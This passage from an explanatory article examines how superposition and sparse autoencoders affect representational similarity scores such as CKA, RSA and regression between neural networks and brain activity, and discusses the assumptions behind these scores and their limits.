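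Suppose one network has a separate neuron for each feature, and a neuron in the other responds equally to three uncorrelated features. That neuron's correlation with each of the three separate neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Two polysemantic networks can also group the same features differently. If one pairs features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, while the other pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1, each neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.5. Longon and colleagues prove that the best-match correlation rises to 1 if a method recovers the shared features exactly from both networks.

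The researchers then trained pairs of small networks on 64 features, each present a tenth of the time. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random initializations, yet they distributed their shared features among the neurons differently. When the researchers compared sparse-autoencoder units instead of neurons, the soft-matching score rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It fell for networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because those networks had few features in common.

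The results for real image networks were also mixed. Longon and colleagues trained two copies each of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Comparing autoencoder units instead of neurons raised the score in a late layer of both networks and in a middle layer of the transformer, but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet-50. They suggest that the middle layer of ResNet-50 has less superposition to undo, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefit. This fits the idea that later layers have rarer features, but nobody measured superposition in either layer.

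For regression, it generally helped to use units for the first network and ordinary neurons for the second. In theory, only the first network needs units, because regression can combine separate features into whatever mixtures the second network uses. Using units for both networks gave lower scores than using neurons for both, except in the small networks with 32 neurons. Longon and colleagues think the errors of two imperfect autoencoders add up.

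The same one-sided approach also works for comparing a network with a brain, since brain scans provide too little data to train a reliable autoencoder. Longon and colleagues used scans of people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. In one person, replacing the networks' neurons with autoencoder units improved predictions of activity in the visual cortex by 13.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer. Three others showed similar patterns. The autoencoders had trained only on the networks' activations, so they had not learned to predict the target, unlike those in the test on CLIP and DINO. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have constructed useful new features instead of undoing superposition.

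### If the assumptions fail

Liu and colleagues' formulas assume that the layer is a linear compression of the features. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for linear encoding ample. But a ReLU on each neuron breaks the assumption, and so does a feature that lies along a curve, as years seem to in Llama 3.1 8B. The Gram matrix then no longer determines the inner products between images. Superposition can still lower the similarity score when the assumption fails, since Longon and colleagues' small networks had a ReLU on each neuron and scored higher once the autoencoders had separated their features.

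Features in real images are also probably correlated and probably vary by different amounts. If C is their covariance matrix, the numerator becomes Tr(G_a C G_b C), so the score also depends on these covariances. This can make the score too high instead of too low. Suppose two networks each store 1,000 features in 100 neurons, in random directions of equal length, and one shared feature has a standard deviation ten times that of the others. If the networks share all their features, the score is about 0.48, up from 0.09 when the features vary equally, but it is about 0.44 even if they share only that one feature.

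Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on ten classes of images shared only about ten dimensions in their last layer before classification, mostly those with the largest variance. CKA gives these dimensions the most weight, so it can be high even if the networks differ in many features that account for less variance.

The third assumption, that the compressions are independent, may be the least realistic. If two networks use the same compression, their score is 1 however few neurons they have. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* reports that the axes along which networks represent their inputs are consistent across artificial networks, and across individual brains. Kornblith and colleagues' wide networks also had CKA scores close to 1, which independent compressions of equally varying features would not produce. The predicted score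 of m/n is therefore a poor estimate for similar networks trained on the same data, although the arrangements can still differ, as in Longon and colleagues' small networks.

Two compressions can be even less alike than independent random ones, which Liu and colleagues call a worst case. For two neurons and five features, the formula for random compressions gives a similarity of 0.25, but the similarity between the two pentagons is 0.

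A low CKA score doesn't prove that features overlap, either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two networks can match in the axes that matter for their task and still have a low score, because they can scale those axes differently. Suppose two networks have separate neurons for hubcaps and windows, and these features are uncorrelated. If hubcap activations are ten times larger than window activations in one network and ten times smaller in the other, CKA is 0.02. Regression gives a perfect score because it can rescale each neuron.

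### What a low score means

Liu and colleagues argue that the three scores measure how similar two sets of activations are under linear comparisons, not whether the underlying features are the same. They therefore do not consider the scores flawed, which is reasonable. A researcher who wants to know how well a weighted sum of one network's neurons predicts activity in a brain can measure this with regression on those neurons. But a poor prediction does not show that the brain and the network represent different things.

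Keeping the geometry in the comparison can also be useful, since one network may have learned, for example, that cars and lorries are similar while the other has not. RSA and CKA would detect this difference, but matching the recovered features one to one would miss it. Kornblith and colleagues say that measuring similarity between networks is an ill-defined problem because it isn't clear which aspects of the activations should count.

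The result of comparing recovered features also depends on the recovery method, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the known problems of sparse autoencoders affect their scores. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer can share as few as 30 per cent of their units, so soft matching between units could make a network look different from itself. Researchers could check this by training two autoencoders on each network. If autoencoders trained on the same network scored 0.60 and those trained on different networks scored 0.55, most of the shortfall from 1 would probably come from the autoencoders.

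Training the autoencoders together, as Liu and colleagues did, keeps the units consistent but also builds similarity into them. Regression from separately trained units to neurons is a better compromise. If two training runs find the same plane but different directions within it, regression gives the same predictions from either set of units. Regression can also correct some cases of absorption, such as the "short" example, but it cannot restore information that the autoencoder failed to capture.
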